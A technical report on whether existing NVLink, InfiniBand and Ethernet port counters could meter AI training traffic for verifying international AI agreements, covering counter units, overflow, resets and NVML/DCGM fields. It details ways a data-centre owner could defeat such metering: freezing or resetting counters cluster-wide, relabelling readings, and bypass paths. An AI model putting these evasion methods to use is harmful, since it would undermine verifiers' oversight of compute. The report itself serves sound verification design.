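# Existing NVLink, InfiniBand and Ethernet port counters as a basis for metering AI chip traffic

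## What port counters record and what a traffic meter would need

A port counter is a running total, such as bytes sent, bytes received, packets or errors, that a network device keeps for one end of a link. In an AI data centre, these counters are found in the accelerators (chips, such as data-centre GPUs, built to run AI training and inference), in the network interface cards (NICs) that connect each server to the network, and in the switches that connect the servers to one another. Operators read them to find bad cables and slow links. They might also help an outsider check a data centre owner's claims about the size of a training run, though this is much harder than finding faults.

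Training a large model occupies hundreds or thousands of accelerators at once, and those that hold copies of the same model must repeatedly combine their gradients, the corrections that training applies to the model's parameters. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026) shows that the amount of data exchanged grows in proportion to the size of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a check based on the fact that inference, the running of a finished model, needs less bandwidth. It describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside link that has enough bandwidth for inference tokens (the fragments of text that go in and out of a model) but not for training gradients. A meter would count the traffic instead of capping it, leaving the links at full speed.

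### The path from one GPU to another

Avesani and colleagues work through a small case, a model like the early GPT-2 on eight GPUs that each hold a full copy. At every update the GPUs have to combine 256 MB of gradients. In the ring all-reduce, a common method for large transfers, the GPUs form a logical ring, cut the gradients into eight chunks of 32 MB and pass one chunk at a time to the next neighbour, seven times to add the chunks up and seven times more to hand the sums round. With p GPUs and M bytes of gradients, each GPU sends

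data sent per GPU = 2 × (p − 1) ÷ p × M

which here comes to 2 × 7/8 × 256 MB, or 448 MB per update. A tree-shaped schedule moves the same total through the system but spreads it unevenly among the GPUs, so one GPU's count means little to a reader who does not know which schedule the software chose.

If the next GPU is in the same server, a 32 MB chunk normally crosses NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, often through an NVSwitch, a chip that connects several GPUs at high speed. The sending GPU adds the chunk's size to the link's transmit total, and the receiving GPU adds it to a receive total. GPUs have several NVLinks, each with its own totals, and a chunk may spread over more than one, so whoever reads the counters has to add up the totals across links.

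To reach a GPU in another server, the chunk first crosses PCI Express (PCIe), the general-purpose connection inside the server, to a NIC. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets NICs move data between the memories of two machines without passing it through the operating system, and NVIDIA's version for GPUs lets the NIC read the chunk directly from GPU memory. The NIC splits the chunk into packets and sends them over InfiniBand, a standardised network with its own management protocol, or over Ethernet, where RDMA is called RoCE. The sending NIC counts the packets as they leave, the switch counts them at both the entry and exit ports, and the receiving NIC counts them on arrival, before it writes the chunk into the other GPU's memory. A route with one switch therefore produces four counts of the same 32 MB, and each additional switch adds two.

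Adding up the counters on every network port in the building would therefore give at least 128 MB for a 32 MB transfer. Adding up only the NICs' transmit counters gives roughly the right figure. The duplicate counts are still useful because the two ends of a cable should agree, except for damaged packets, so a mismatch suggests a fault or a false reading.

Training data, checkpoints (saved copies of a model in progress) and logs usually travel over a separate front-end network, while the GPUs exchange gradients over the back-end network just described. The port totals also don't show what the traffic contains, so a gigabyte of gradients and a gigabyte of backup files raise a byte counter by the same amount.

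### Totals, rates and samples

A cumulative counter starts at zero and only rises. Its rate is the difference between two readings divided by the time between them. A sample covers only one interval. One field in NVIDIA's *high frequency primary telemetry fields*, for example, gives the bytes that passed through a port during the sample period. If a reading is missed, the next reading of a cumulative counter still includes the traffic from the gap, whereas the bytes in a lost sample go uncounted. Training traffic also comes in bursts a few milliseconds long, at close to the full speed of the link, separated by quiet stretches of computation. Averaging the rate over a minute hides those bursts, although the cumulative total still includes their bytes.

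A port counter's reading also depends on which bytes the device counts. Payload bytes are the data the application sends, and raw bytes also include the headers and control information that the protocol adds. NVIDIA's command-line tool can report NVLink totals as payload alone or, where the hardware supports it, as payload plus protocol overhead, according to help text reproduced in *Got a message "Failed to get throughput counters"*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Avesani and colleagues put the overhead at roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the payload on PCIe for large transfers, and at a few per cent for RDMA between servers under favourable conditions. They give no figure for NVLink because the protocol is proprietary. Retransmissions further raise the raw count without moving new data.

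According to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Port Counters*, the transmit counter covers the bytes of each packet between its opening marker and its final checksum. It excludes packets that only manage the link, but may include packets that contain errors. It counts in units of four bytes, although the manual's heading reads "in bytes", so a reader who relies on the heading could be off by a factor of four.

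Software can reset or freeze a counter as well as read it. The tool in the forum thread has an option that resets all NVLink error counters to zero, and an older option for resetting the traffic counters is marked as deprecated. NVIDIA's *NvLink Methods* documents a function that freezes a link's transmit and receive counters, so data can keep flowing without being counted. Writing to a counter, in the strict sense, means setting it to any chosen value, so anyone able to do this could falsify the total.

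### Overflow

A counter of n bits can hold 2^n different values, and on a busy link it runs out of them sooner or later. The shortest time follows from three numbers:

time to overflow = 2^n × unit ÷ link rate

To calculate how long a counter lasts before it wraps to zero, the link rate has to be in the same unit as the counter. A link of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 million bytes per second, so a 32-bit counter of single bytes lasts 4,294,967,296 ÷ 125,000,000, or about 34 seconds. McCloghrie and Kastenholz (2000) give the same figure in *The Interfaces Group MIB*, an internet specification for interface statistics. They chose 64-bit counters over a coarser unit of 1,024 bytes, because with the coarser unit the total on a quiet link would stay still and then jump, and an engineer would see bursts that never happened. GÉANT, the European research network, calculates that a 64-bit counter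 of bytes lasts 46.8 years at 100 gigabits per second.

Some counters wrap when they reach their maximum, meaning they return to zero and keep counting. Suppose a 32-bit byte counter reads 4,294,000,000 and then, at the next reading, 1,000,000. Adding 2^32 to the second number and subtracting the first gives 1,967,296 bytes, which is exact if the counter wrapped only once. Each additional wrap between readings makes the result about 4.3 GB too low, and the reader cannot detect the error from the counter alone. A contributor to the NANOG mailing list, a forum for North American network operators, recommends taking at least two clean readings per wrap.

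If the counter saturates, it stops at its largest value, which makes the saturation easy to recognise. Red Hat's *InfiniBand performance counter stops counting at 4.3 billion* describes InfiniBand data and packet totals that stick at 4,294,967,295. After that, any two readings differ by zero however much traffic the link carried, and later readings can't recover the missing count. Only a reset starts the count again, so whoever reads the counter has to do so before it fills and needs permission to clear it.

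Whether a counter wraps or saturates depends more on convention than on hardware. When a device must report a 64-bit total in a 32-bit field, McCloghrie and Kastenholz have it report the lowest 32 bits, which wrap. *IB/mlx4* (Dibbiny, 2015), a patch to the Linux driver for one family of adapters, instead caps the 32-bit field at its maximum for RoCE ports, because the InfiniBand specification requires a counter to saturate.

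### Eight requirements for a meter

Port counters were built for maintenance, and none of this is a fault for that purpose. Network switches and cables accounted for 35 of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's language model Llama 3 405B, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026). An operator with that sort of problem wants to know which link is failing and whether the errors are recent. An older Cisco manual for InfiniBand equipment puts connection counters under "Performance Management", with an error status beside each connection. The reset is meant to let a technician clear an error counter, run the job again and look for new errors.

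A verifier, the party that checks a claim, has a different problem, because the owner of the machines may want the total to come out low. Electricity metering has long had the same problem, and the European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014) sets legal requirements for measuring instruments so that every party can trust the result. A traffic meter for AI chips would need to meet eight similar requirements. A port counter may work well as a port counter without meeting all of them.

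1. It covers every relevant path. An electricity meter registers only the current that flows through it, and a cable laid around it takes consumption off the bill. In a cluster the ways round include NVLink, the front-end network and lines to other sites. The last of these matters because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out one large training run together.

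2. It counts accurately. European law gives every class of meter a maximum permissible error. For the metering of electricity at vehicle chargers, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706* (2026) sets it at 2, 1 or 0.5 per cent in the main working range, depending on the accuracy class. A verifier who mistook raw bytes for payload on PCIe would miss even the loosest of those limits.

3. It loses nothing between readings. An electricity meter sold in the EU must have enough digits to run for 4,000 hours at full load, more than five months, before the display returns to its initial value. A monthly visit is therefore enough. The 32-bit counter in the example above would need a visit every half minute.

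4. It shows resets. The total on a household meter must not be resettable during use. Network counters can restart for innocent reasons, so the practical demand is that a restart leaves a mark. Suppose a port reads 900 GB in the morning, someone clears it at ten, and it reads 950 GB in the evening. The difference looks like a quiet day of 50 GB, when the link carried at least 950. McCloghrie and Kastenholz provide a field for the time of the last break in a counter, and tell monitoring software to discard any difference that spans one. That exposes the gap but does not fill it.

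5. The total survives a restart. After a power cut, an electricity meter must keep its reading available for at least four months. A network card that begins again from zero when its server reboots has lost whatever passed since the last reading, and an owner who can reboot at will can choose the moment. McCloghrie and Kastenholz allow that a device may be unable to keep its totals at all if they sit on removable hardware.

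6. Each reading belongs to one identified device. A household meter bears an identity marking, so that nobody pays for the flat next door. Network equipment has something similar: NVIDIA's telemetry fields include identifiers for the node and the port. Such an identifier is only text, however, and an owner could copy the label of a busy machine onto the figures of an idle one.

7. The device signs and dates each reading. A supplier cannot settle a bill from a figure without a date, and once the figure arrives from a distance there has to be some way of tracing it to the meter. The European Union's amendment requires that traceability for electricity meters, under national rules that apply from 10 October 2028. For a port counter the natural means would be a digital signature, which the device computes with a secret key of its own and which anyone with the matching public key can check. The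 signature has to cover the time as well as the total, or the owner could hand in last month's quiet reading again.

8. The owner cannot alter the count unnoticed. Under the 2014 directive a meter must have no feature likely to help fraud, and its security measures must leave evidence of any intervention; a broken seal on the casing is the familiar case. Resetting and freezing, so handy to an engineer, are exactly such features once the engineer's employer has a reason to cheat. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheating comes from well-resourced states, with the machines in their own buildings. A signature is no cure by itself, since a device with a frozen counter would sign the frozen total as readily as a true one.

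## InfiniBand port counters in the specification and tools

The InfiniBand specification requires every device to count its traffic and report the totals over the network on request. Each adapter and switch runs a performance management agent, as O'Reilly's *The Role of Performance Management (PM)* describes. A performance manager, usually a program on another machine, sends requests to the agent, which carries them out and in most cases returns a result.

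### The agent and its messages

The request is a 256-byte message called a management datagram (MAD). O'Reilly's *Performance Management MAD Format* shows a header that holds the message's class (here, performance), a method and an attribute number. The method is usually Get, which reads, or Set, which writes. An attribute is a table of related counters, and the last 192 bytes of the message have room for it. To read the counters for port 1 of a switch, a program sends a Get for the attribute PortCounters (0x12) with the port-selection field set to 1, and the agent returns the table filled in.

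O'Reilly's *Mandatory Performance Attributes* includes PortCounters and describes its counters as always running. A second table, PortCountersExtended, holds the traffic totals in wider fields. It is optional, according to Arch Linux's *perfquery(8)*, the manual page for the usual command-line tool for these counters. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* explains that the agent may collect its data from a component's hardware, firmware or software, so the counts may not come straight from a hardware register.

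Lameter (2015), in *[PATCH 0/3] IB 64 bit counter support*, sets out the position and width of each field for the Linux kernel:

| Counter | PortCounters | PortCountersExtended |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent, data received | 32 bits each | 64 bits each |
| Packets sent, packets received | 32 bits each | 64 bits each |
| Packets to one destination (unicast) and to several (multicast), sent and received | none | 64 bits each |
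| Errors, discards and link failures | 4, 8 or 16 bits each | none in this patch |

The narrow error fields are adequate for maintenance. The four-bit counter of buffer overruns stops at 15, but a technician who sees that value already knows that the port needs attention. For traffic totals, there is no comparable value above which further counting is unnecessary.

### Which octets count, and in what unit

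The data counters cover the part of a packet between the start delimiter and the final checksum. This part holds the routing and transport headers, the data, and an inner checksum that doesn't change in transit. Each switch recalculates the final checksum. The counters exclude link packets, which neighbouring ports exchange for flow control.

NVIDIA's manual describes the count of transmitted data as "including" the octets between the delimiter and the checksum, but for received data it lists the same octets as "excluded". This is almost certainly an error, since excluding them would leave nothing to count. The one real peculiarity of the receive counter is that its total may include the excess when a packet exceeds the maximum length.

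The manual for UFM, NVIDIA's software for managing InfiniBand networks, puts the misleading heading "in bytes" over values that the text defines as octets (bytes of eight bits) divided by four. NVIDIA's telemetry field for bytes per sample period, PortXmitDataExtended, confusingly has almost the same name as the cumulative field, which has a different unit and meaning. The kernel documentation, *sysfs interface common for all infiniband devices*, adds the word "lanes" after the divisor, as if the four came from the four lanes of a typical cable. *Operations and Administration*, a manual for another vendor's switch, labels the figures most clearly, as 32-bit words.

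These labels mislead people. User_QH55X (2020) asked in *IB Network measurement*, an Oracle forum post, whether each count stood for eight bytes, which would have doubled the true figure. It is just as easy to undercount. UFM calculates link utilisation by dividing the increase in transmitted data by the link's capacity, and a program that copied this formula without first multiplying the count by four would show a full link as 25 per cent busy.

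### A third of a second

A 32-bit data counter that counts in units of four octets holds about 17.2 GB. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 GB each second at full rate, so it would fill the counter in 0.34 seconds. In the earlier example of eight GPUs that each sent 448 MB per update, a port that carried all of one GPU's traffic would fill its counter during the 39th update.

The same calculation gives about 47 years for a 64-bit counter. This matches GÉANT's figure for a byte counter at 100 gigabits per second, because the unit here is four times as large and the link is four times as fast.

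Packet counters take longer to reach their limit. A full 400-gigabit link sends about 12 million packets a second if each is about 4,100 octets, close to the largest size InfiniBand allows. A 32-bit packet counter then reaches its limit in about six minutes, or sooner if the packets are smaller.

Red Hat's note on counters that stick at 4,294,967,295 covers versions 6 and 7 of its Linux distribution, with ConnectX adapters that use the mlx4 or mlx5 driver and perfquery as the monitoring tool. By default, perfquery reads the basic PortCounters table, and with the option -x it reads the extended table instead. The basic table's narrow counters are a more likely cause than the hardware, because ConnectX adapters were among the best equipped for 64-bit counting, as the kernel developers' discussion below shows.

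The forum user had hit the same limit on a link between two Oracle systems. Both data counters stood at 4,294,967,295 in three successive readings, while the packet counters kept rising. Between the first two readings, seven seconds apart, the port sent 117,960 packets. Depending on their size, they could have carried anywhere from a few megabytes to almost 490 MB. After a data counter stops, the packet count can therefore still prove that the link was busy and set an upper bound on the data carried, but it can't give the actual amount.

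OpenSM tries to compensate for small counters by reading them frequently. It is an open-source subnet manager, the program that discovers the devices on an InfiniBand network, gives them addresses and configures them. Its performance manager reads each port in turn, adds the counts to its own 64-bit totals, and resets any counter that is about three-quarters full. The guide to this feature says that data counts will still be lost on fast links, and that sweeping the network quickly enough "for even a DDR link is not practical". DDR is an old generation with about 16 gigabits per second of usable bandwidth on a common four-lane link, so its 32-bit counter took more than eight seconds to fill.

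The guide's sample configuration runs a sweep every 180 seconds. A full 400-gigabit link carries 9,000 GB in that time, but a 32-bit counter can record only 17.2 GB, less than 0.2% of the total. The basic table is therefore useless for measuring data volume on current hardware, and a meter would have to rely on the extended table.

### Which adapters and drivers offer 64 bits

Linux had no general support for the wide counters when Lameter proposed it in December 2015. His reason was that the byte counter "wrapped" several times a minute. InfiniBand counters are supposed to stop at their maximum rather than wrap, but a counter that another program regularly resets would look much the same to him.

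In the replies, Ira Weiny, another kernel developer, expected no trouble with the qib driver for Intel adapters or with mlx4, and thought mlx5 should be fine too, though he did not have that hardware. The ocrdma driver for Emulex adapters would break. Intel's Omni-Path adapters kept all their hardware counters in 64 bits, but their driver did not yet respond to requests for the extended table.

Jason Gunthorpe was less confident. He kept running into systems whose agents might answer the request for the extended table even though several of its counters were "wired to 0". He could not say which hardware was at fault. For a meter, this is worse than a missing table, because a busy link would look idle. Lameter (2015) later reported that employees of Mellanox, the maker of ConnectX adapters and now part of NVIDIA, had said on a conference call that extended counters were always available. This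 does not explain the zeros Gunthorpe described.

In the version that reviewers approved, Lameter (2015), in *[PATCH 0/3] IB core*, has the kernel first query each device for its capabilities. If the device reports the full extended set, Linux shows all eight wide counters. If it has wide data and packet totals but no separate unicast and multicast counts, Linux shows only the four totals. Linux uses 32-bit counters for any other device. Doug Ledford committed the change, Lameter's *IB/core*, to the kernel.

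According to NVIDIA's *Networking IBUtils2 Utility Documentation*, the diagnostic program ibdiagnet, which scans a whole network, now collects the wide PortCountersExtended table by default. Overflow is therefore no longer a problem on a current NVIDIA network, provided that the monitoring software reads this table and someone checks that its counters increase with traffic.

### The same counters as files in Linux

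On a Linux server, a program can read the local adapter's counters without perfquery. The kernel presents them in sysfs, a directory tree of small text files that show the state of devices. For instance, the file port_xmit_data, under the adapter and port, holds the counter for transmitted data. In Lameter's code, when a program opens this file, the kernel sends a Get request to the adapter's own agent and prints the answer. Because the file shows the same counter that perfquery reads, a reset through the agent appears there immediately.

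Gunthorpe disliked this arrangement. He wanted the files to show counters that wrap and never reset, "something that doesn't zero after the SM [subnet manager] samples it". His complaint suggests that in some installations the management software routinely cleared the counts, and other programs on the same machine had to cope with the resets.

The file port_xmit_data may hold a 32-bit or 64-bit counter, and its name is the same either way. If the same directory has files for unicast and multicast packets, the device has the full extended set and the counter is 64-bit. Without those files, it may be either width. An older layout included the width in the file name. *Any pointers to the what the fields in the sysfs for infiniband*, a question to a mailing list for builders of computing clusters, shows a separate directory on an mlx5 adapter with a file named port_rcv_data_64.

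Some adapters have further counters in a directory named hw_counters. The kernel refreshes these only when a program reads them, and at most once per "lifespan", a setting that defaults to 10 milliseconds and that a user can raise to 10 seconds. Two readings closer together than the lifespan may return the same stale value, so a program that samples a short burst has to check the setting first.

### Resetting a port

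The perfquery manual page documents two options for resetting a port's counters. The option -r reads the counters and then resets them, and -R resets them without reading them. With -x in front, either option acts on the extended counters.

Reading a counter and then resetting it takes two steps, and the reset erases the count of any traffic carried between them. On a full 400-gigabit link, a delay of one millisecond leaves 50 MB uncounted. Letting the counter run without resets avoids this loss.

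A 16-bit mask selects which counters to clear. Arch Linux's examples include 0x0fff, which clears only the error counters, and 0xf000, which clears only the others. The mask 0xf000 sets the top four bits, and in Lameter's list of fields, counters 12 to 15 are data sent, data received, packets sent and packets received. Setting just one of those bits should therefore clear one total and leave the others unchanged. A port might then show no data sent but millions of packets sent, and a careful reader would notice the mismatch.

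The port can be anywhere on the network. The user identifies it by its local identifier (LID), an address assigned by the subnet manager, or by its globally unique identifier (GUID), a 64-bit number stored on the device. The command "perfquery -R 32 2 0xf000" clears the traffic counters of port 2 on the device with LID 32, and another option extends a reset to all of a device's ports.

Other tools can clear the traffic counts of an entire cluster with one command from one machine. According to an earlier NVIDIA UFM manual, the command ibclearcounters clears all port counters on the subnet. NVIDIA's *Port Counters* describes the ibdiagnet option --pc as resetting both the basic and the extended tables across the network.

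### What a reset requires

The first barrier is file permissions on the machine that sends the command. These utilities send management datagrams directly through a kernel module called ib_umad, and almost all of them can work without contacting the subnet manager, according to NVIDIA's *Diagnostic Tools*. Linux exposes this module as a device file, and any user with permission to read and write the file can send datagrams. Los Alamos National Laboratory's slides *10 MKeys* warn about machines where every user has this permission, because ordinary users could then flood the network or disable ports. With stricter permissions, the sender needs administrator rights on one host.

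The device at the other end can also require the request to contain a number called a key. The best-known key is the management key, or M_Key, which perfquery has an option to supply. According to NVIDIA's *Security Features*, however, the M_Key covers message classes 0x01 and 0x81, which the subnet manager uses to configure ports, while requests for counters belong to class 0x04. NVIDIA also offers a firmware setting that stops a host from sending subnet management packets, but it does not cover the general management packets that perfquery uses.

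NVIDIA's security overview describes a key for class 0x04, the performance management key (PM_Key), which can optionally limit who may reset counters. It must be an addition to the original design, because O'Reilly's layout of the message has no field for a key, only 40 reserved bytes. According to NVIDIA's *Security Keys*, the diagnostic tool ibdiagnet accepts a PM key for networks where the subnet manager has generated and distributed one.

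It is much less clear how an operator would make the subnet manager do so. The overview that describes the PM_Key omits it from its table of the keys that NVIDIA's implementation supports. The current UFM manual explains how to configure four other kinds of class key but has no entry for this one. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* advises operators to enable keys "for every class in use" but gives no step for class 0x04. NVIDIA's *parameter changes* lists settings up to version 5.28.1 of the subnet manager, and none is for a PM key. When NVIDIA added periodic key changes to its Quantum-2 switch firmware, the classes it named did not include the performance class.

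An operator who follows these guidelines exactly ends up with counters that no key protects from a reset, although the protection may exist undocumented or a customer may be able to get it from NVIDIA another way. Even a working PM_Key would only restrict who can send the reset command. InfiniBand keys are access tokens, not cryptographic keys, so a PM_Key would not sign the counter readings.

Partitions, which divide an InfiniBand network into groups of ports that may communicate with each other, somewhat limit which machines can reach an adapter's agent. NVIDIA recommends making ordinary machines "limited" members of the default partition, and limited members can exchange packets only with full members, such as the UFM server. One customer's server should then be unable to reach the agent on another customer's adapter through that partition. This protects tenants from each other, but the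 operator, who assigns the memberships, keeps full access.

### Restarts and interrupted links

The optional event counters stop when every bit is 1, and writing zero clears them. They all contain zero after a device reset, according to O'Reilly's *Optional PM Attributes*, so restarting the switch or adapter should restart the totals from zero. On some Intel adapters, an administrator can reset the chip without turning off the power by writing "reset" to a file that the qib and Omni-Path drivers provide, as long as no program is using the chip's resources.

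The totals in PortCounters presumably survive when a link drops and comes back. One field counts the times a link failed to recover and went down, and another counts successful recoveries. Neither could build up a history if every interruption cleared the table. This is an inference from the purpose of the fields, and an inspector would want to test it on each model of adapter and switch.

The tables don't show when the count began. The forum user asked what period the figures covered and whether it began with the last reboot of the switch, but nobody answered. OpenSM addresses this gap in its own records by printing a "since" date beside each port. It also detects resets by other programs and adjusts its totals, although it can't recover bytes that passed between its last reading and the reset. NVIDIA's *low frequency secondary telemetry fields* include the time since the last clearing,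 in milliseconds, but it applies to physical-layer statistics, such as bit errors, and not to the data totals.

### Counts by service level, operation and sample

perfquery can also request data sent and received by service level, again in units of four octets. A service level is a number in each packet that the network uses to prioritise the packet. If an operator gave gradient traffic its own level, these counters would separate it from storage traffic on the same port. However, the operator's software assigns the levels, so the split is accurate only if that software labels traffic correctly.

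Other optional counters break traffic down by operation code or by virtual lane. The operation code is the field that distinguishes, for example, an RDMA write from an acknowledgement, and a virtual lane is one of several queues that share a cable. Counts by operation code could help show how much of the traffic was bulk data. Support for all of these counters depends on the device model, and ibdiagnet collects the counts by service level and lane only on request, so a verifier could not expect to find them in every cluster's existing records.

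The specification also lets a manager sample events on a port. The manager sends a Set request for the PortSamplesControl attribute, which selects the port and one or more events and starts a sampling session. The device counts those events during the session, and the manager then fetches the results from a companion table. Engineers can use this to examine a congested port closely for a short time. A verifier could use it to examine the pattern of a training job's traffic, but not to measure the volume.

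## NVLink counters in NVIDIA's documentation

A meter that read only InfiniBand ports would miss the gradients that GPUs in one server exchange over NVLink. Unlike InfiniBand, NVLink has no public specification, so an outsider has to piece together a description of its counters from the manuals for two NVIDIA tools. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) lets other software read a GPU's state. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is a monitoring service for large numbers of GPUs that takes some of its values from NVML. The two offer several overlapping sets of NVLink counts, with different units and starting points.

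### The withdrawn controls

NVML's original functions for NVLink traffic cover GPUs from the Pascal generation of 2016 onward. They give each link two "utilisation counters", numbered 0 and 1, each with one value for received traffic and one for transmitted traffic. A program was supposed to configure a counter before reading it, because the counters had no default state. A reading therefore meant little without knowledge of the configuration. If a second program changed the configuration, the first would go on collecting numbers that measured something else.

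Software could also freeze or reset either counter, but the 9 September 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* marks configuring, freezing and resetting these counters as "no longer supported". NVIDIA has also deprecated the function that reads them and directs programmers to newer fields.

This helps metering, since the owner loses the simplest way to pause or clear a count. How much it helps depends on the driver, and the guide doesn't give the version in which support ended. It still lists the old functions with their arguments and return codes, so an older driver may well support them. An inspector would have to find out which driver a machine runs and then try the calls.

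A single call still resets all of a link's error counters to zero. This doesn't change the byte totals, but it can erase evidence of damaged packets that would explain a mismatch between the two ends of a link. NVIDIA lists a "no permission" error for changing a link's bandwidth mode but not for this reset. Any user may be able to clear the counters, or the list may just be incomplete.

### Throughput fields in KiB

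NVIDIA's *Field Value Enums* describes four replacement fields, which report data sent and data received, each as payload alone or as payload plus protocol overhead. To read a field, a program passes the field's number and a link number. If it passes the largest possible unsigned integer instead of a link number, NVML returns the sum over all the GPU's links.

These fields are best read as running totals, although the word "throughput" in their names suggests a rate. Their unit is KiB (1,024 bytes), not KiB per second, and NVIDIA describes the group as "throughput counters". The 448 MB that each GPU sends per update in the earlier example would raise the payload total by 437,500 KiB.

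Treating a KiB as 1,000 bytes instead of 1,024 makes the result 2.3 per cent too low, an error larger than the 2 per cent limit for vehicle chargers mentioned earlier.

The payload and raw totals can also be used to measure NVLink's protocol overhead, for which Avesani and colleagues could give no figure. Anyone with access to a suitable GPU can send a known amount of data and compare the increases in the two totals. The ratio may also be a clue to the type of traffic, since small messages usually carry more overhead per byte of payload than large transfers do.

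Not every GPU supports both counts. In the developer-forum thread mentioned earlier, a user asked for the raw throughput of an A100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2020, and received the message "Failed to get throughput counters". The A100 probably lacks the hardware support that the tool's help text lists as a requirement for the raw count. A rule that required reporting in raw bytes would leave out such GPUs. The error message makes the failure visible, unlike the zeros that Gunthorpe described on some InfiniBand systems.

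### Byte and packet totals in NVLink 5

For NVLink 5, the version in the Blackwell generation, NVML adds totals of bytes and packets sent and received, which a program reads one link at a time. Dividing bytes by packets gives the average packet size, which the KiB fields can't provide.

NVIDIA describes the first of these as "Total Tx bytes on the link in NVLink5", where Tx means transmit. It doesn't specify whether the bytes include protocol overhead. An operator could find out by reading the new totals and the KiB fields before and after the same transfer. The increase in the byte total should match either the payload or the raw figure.

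The documentation also doesn't specify whether the byte totals include retransmissions. If they do, the sender's total could rise faster than the amount of new data on a bad link, though the difference should be small on a healthy one. NVML has separate fields for blocks transmitted and for "retry blocks", so a reader can work out what share of a link's transmissions were repeats.

The error fields for NVLink 5 resemble InfiniBand's. They include discarded packets, buffer overruns, local link integrity errors and a deprecated count of dropped packets on "VL15", the virtual lane that InfiniBand reserves for managing the network. DCGM also has an NVLink field with the description "InfiniBand Port Counter: Port Transmit Wait". NVIDIA seems to have based at least part of NVLink 5's counting on the InfiniBand design. If the byte totals come from the same design, the hardware may count in units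 of four octets, which software converts to bytes, and the counters may stop at their maximum instead of wrapping. This is only an inference from the names, and a meter should not depend on it.

### Flit samples on Rubin GPUs

For Rubin (the generation after Blackwell) and newer GPUs, NVML has a call that returns a batch of past readings for each link, given as raw counts of flits sent and received. A flit, short for flow-control digit, is a small fixed-size piece of a packet. NVIDIA says the system takes a sample roughly every 100 milliseconds and recommends collecting the samples about every two seconds. A program that waits longer may lose some samples if the GPU can't store enough to cover the gap.

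The amount of data in one interval follows from the link's speed. NVML reports that speed in megabytes per second, but the manual gives no figure for Rubin. Blackwell and newer GPUs also have a reduced-bandwidth mode, so the speed is partly a matter of settings. For comparison with the previous section, suppose that a link carries 50 GB per second in each direction, the same as a 400-gigabit InfiniBand link:

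data per sample = 50 GB per second × 0.1 seconds = 5 GB

A two-second collection would then yield 20 samples per direction, covering up to 100 GB. According to DCGM's documentation, a Rubin GPU has 36 links, so it could send 180 GB during one sampling interval at this speed.

NVIDIA does not specify whether each sample is a running total or a count for its own interval. The manual describes each sample as a "raw TX flit counter" or its receive equivalent, which suggests a running total. In that case, a lost sample removes only information about when the traffic occurred. If each sample covers only its own interval, the byte count is lost too. For example, if the GPU stores 20 samples and a delay in the monitoring program leaves five seconds between collections, 30 samples are lost. On a full link, they would represent 150 GB in each direction.

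The documentation also omits the size of a flit, which is needed to convert the counts into bytes. A reader who assumed 16 bytes when the real size was 32 would report half the actual traffic. A calibration transfer could reveal the size if it was large enough to make the control traffic negligible. The calibration would also have to show whether the link counts empty flits while it is idle.

The sampling is too coarse to show how traffic varies within a short burst. At 50 GB per second, the 448 MB from the example would cross one link in 9 milliseconds and fall within one sample, or at most two. But the sampling is fine enough to show the timing of a job's updates if they come a second or more apart. The KiB totals could show the same timing only if a program read them several times a second. With sampling, the system takes the readings and the program collects them later.

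Storing every sample is practical. A GPU with 36 links produces 720 values per second if the system samples both directions ten times a second. For 10,000 GPUs, at eight bytes per value and without timestamps, that comes to 58 MB per second, or about 5 TB per day.

### Totals and rates in GPM and DCGM

NVML also has a group of performance metrics called GPM. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* lists NVLink traffic as both rates and totals. The rates are in MiB (1,048,576 bytes) per second and are available for each link and for all links combined. The totals are in bytes "since reboot" and are available only for individual links, so anyone who wants a combined total has to add them up. Both the rates and the totals use "read" for received traffic and "write" for transmitted traffic. The GPM totals are the better documented choice for a meter, because their description gives a unit and at least an approximate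 starting point.

DCGM's fields are harder to classify as rates or cumulative counts. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* describes one pair as the "total number of bytes" sent and received over NVLink, including headers and payload, but two details suggest that these are rates. First, the instructions for the matching per-link fields are to add the sent and received values to get the link's "bandwidth". Second, DCGM has two pairs of PCIe fields, and the pair described as a "cumulative counter" has names ending in TOTAL. The NVLink pair lacks that ending and is named in the same style as the other PCIe pair.

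Confusing the two forms would make a measurement badly wrong. On a link running at a steady 50 GB per second, a rate field returns the same value at every reading. A program written for totals would subtract one reading from the next, get zero and report the link as idle.

DCGM also has fields that count total bytes and packets in each direction, but they work only on NVLink 5 and later. DCGM returns only the sum over all of the GPU's links, whereas NVML gives the figures for each link. A third group, the "throughput" fields, has no stated unit.

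| Source of the reading | Form | Unit | Bytes included | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML throughput fields | running total | KiB | payload or raw | one link or all |
| NVML fields for NVLink 5 | running total | bytes, packets | not stated | one link |
| NVML telemetry for Rubin or newer | sampled counter | flits | raw | one link |
| GPM rates | rate | MiB per second | not stated | one link or all |
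| GPM totals | total since reboot | bytes | not stated | one link |
| DCGM profiling fields | probably a rate | bytes | headers and payload | one link or all |
| DCGM fields for NVLink 5 | running total | bytes, packets | not stated | all links |
| DCGM throughput fields | not stated | not stated | not stated | one link or all |

DCGM recently added two profiling fields that take the link number as an argument. According to NVIDIA's description, they use the GPM metric for the chosen link. However, GPM has both a rate and a total for every link, and the description doesn't specify which DCGM uses.

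The older fields have a separate number for each link, so monitoring software can miss links that aren't on its list. In DCGM these fields cover links 0 to 17, and an older set in NVML stops at 11. A Rubin GPU has 36 links, so a program that reads only links 0 to 17 would report half the true traffic if traffic were spread evenly. Nothing would look wrong, because each of the 18 readings would be correct. NVML has a field for the number of NVLinks on a device, and monitoring software should check its list of links against that number.

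The older entries add to the confusion because many of them use "lane" to mean a link. In the newer error fields, "lane" has its usual meaning of one of the parallel paths inside a link.

NVIDIA doesn't specify in the DCGM field catalogue how often DCGM refreshes its NVLink values or who may read them, though it gives such details for some other fields. For example, it recommends checking one field every second, and for another it requires the DCGM service to run as root, the administrator account, unless someone has enabled the feature in advance. NVML's return codes don't clarify who may read the NVLink counters either, because the functions that read them don't list a permission error.

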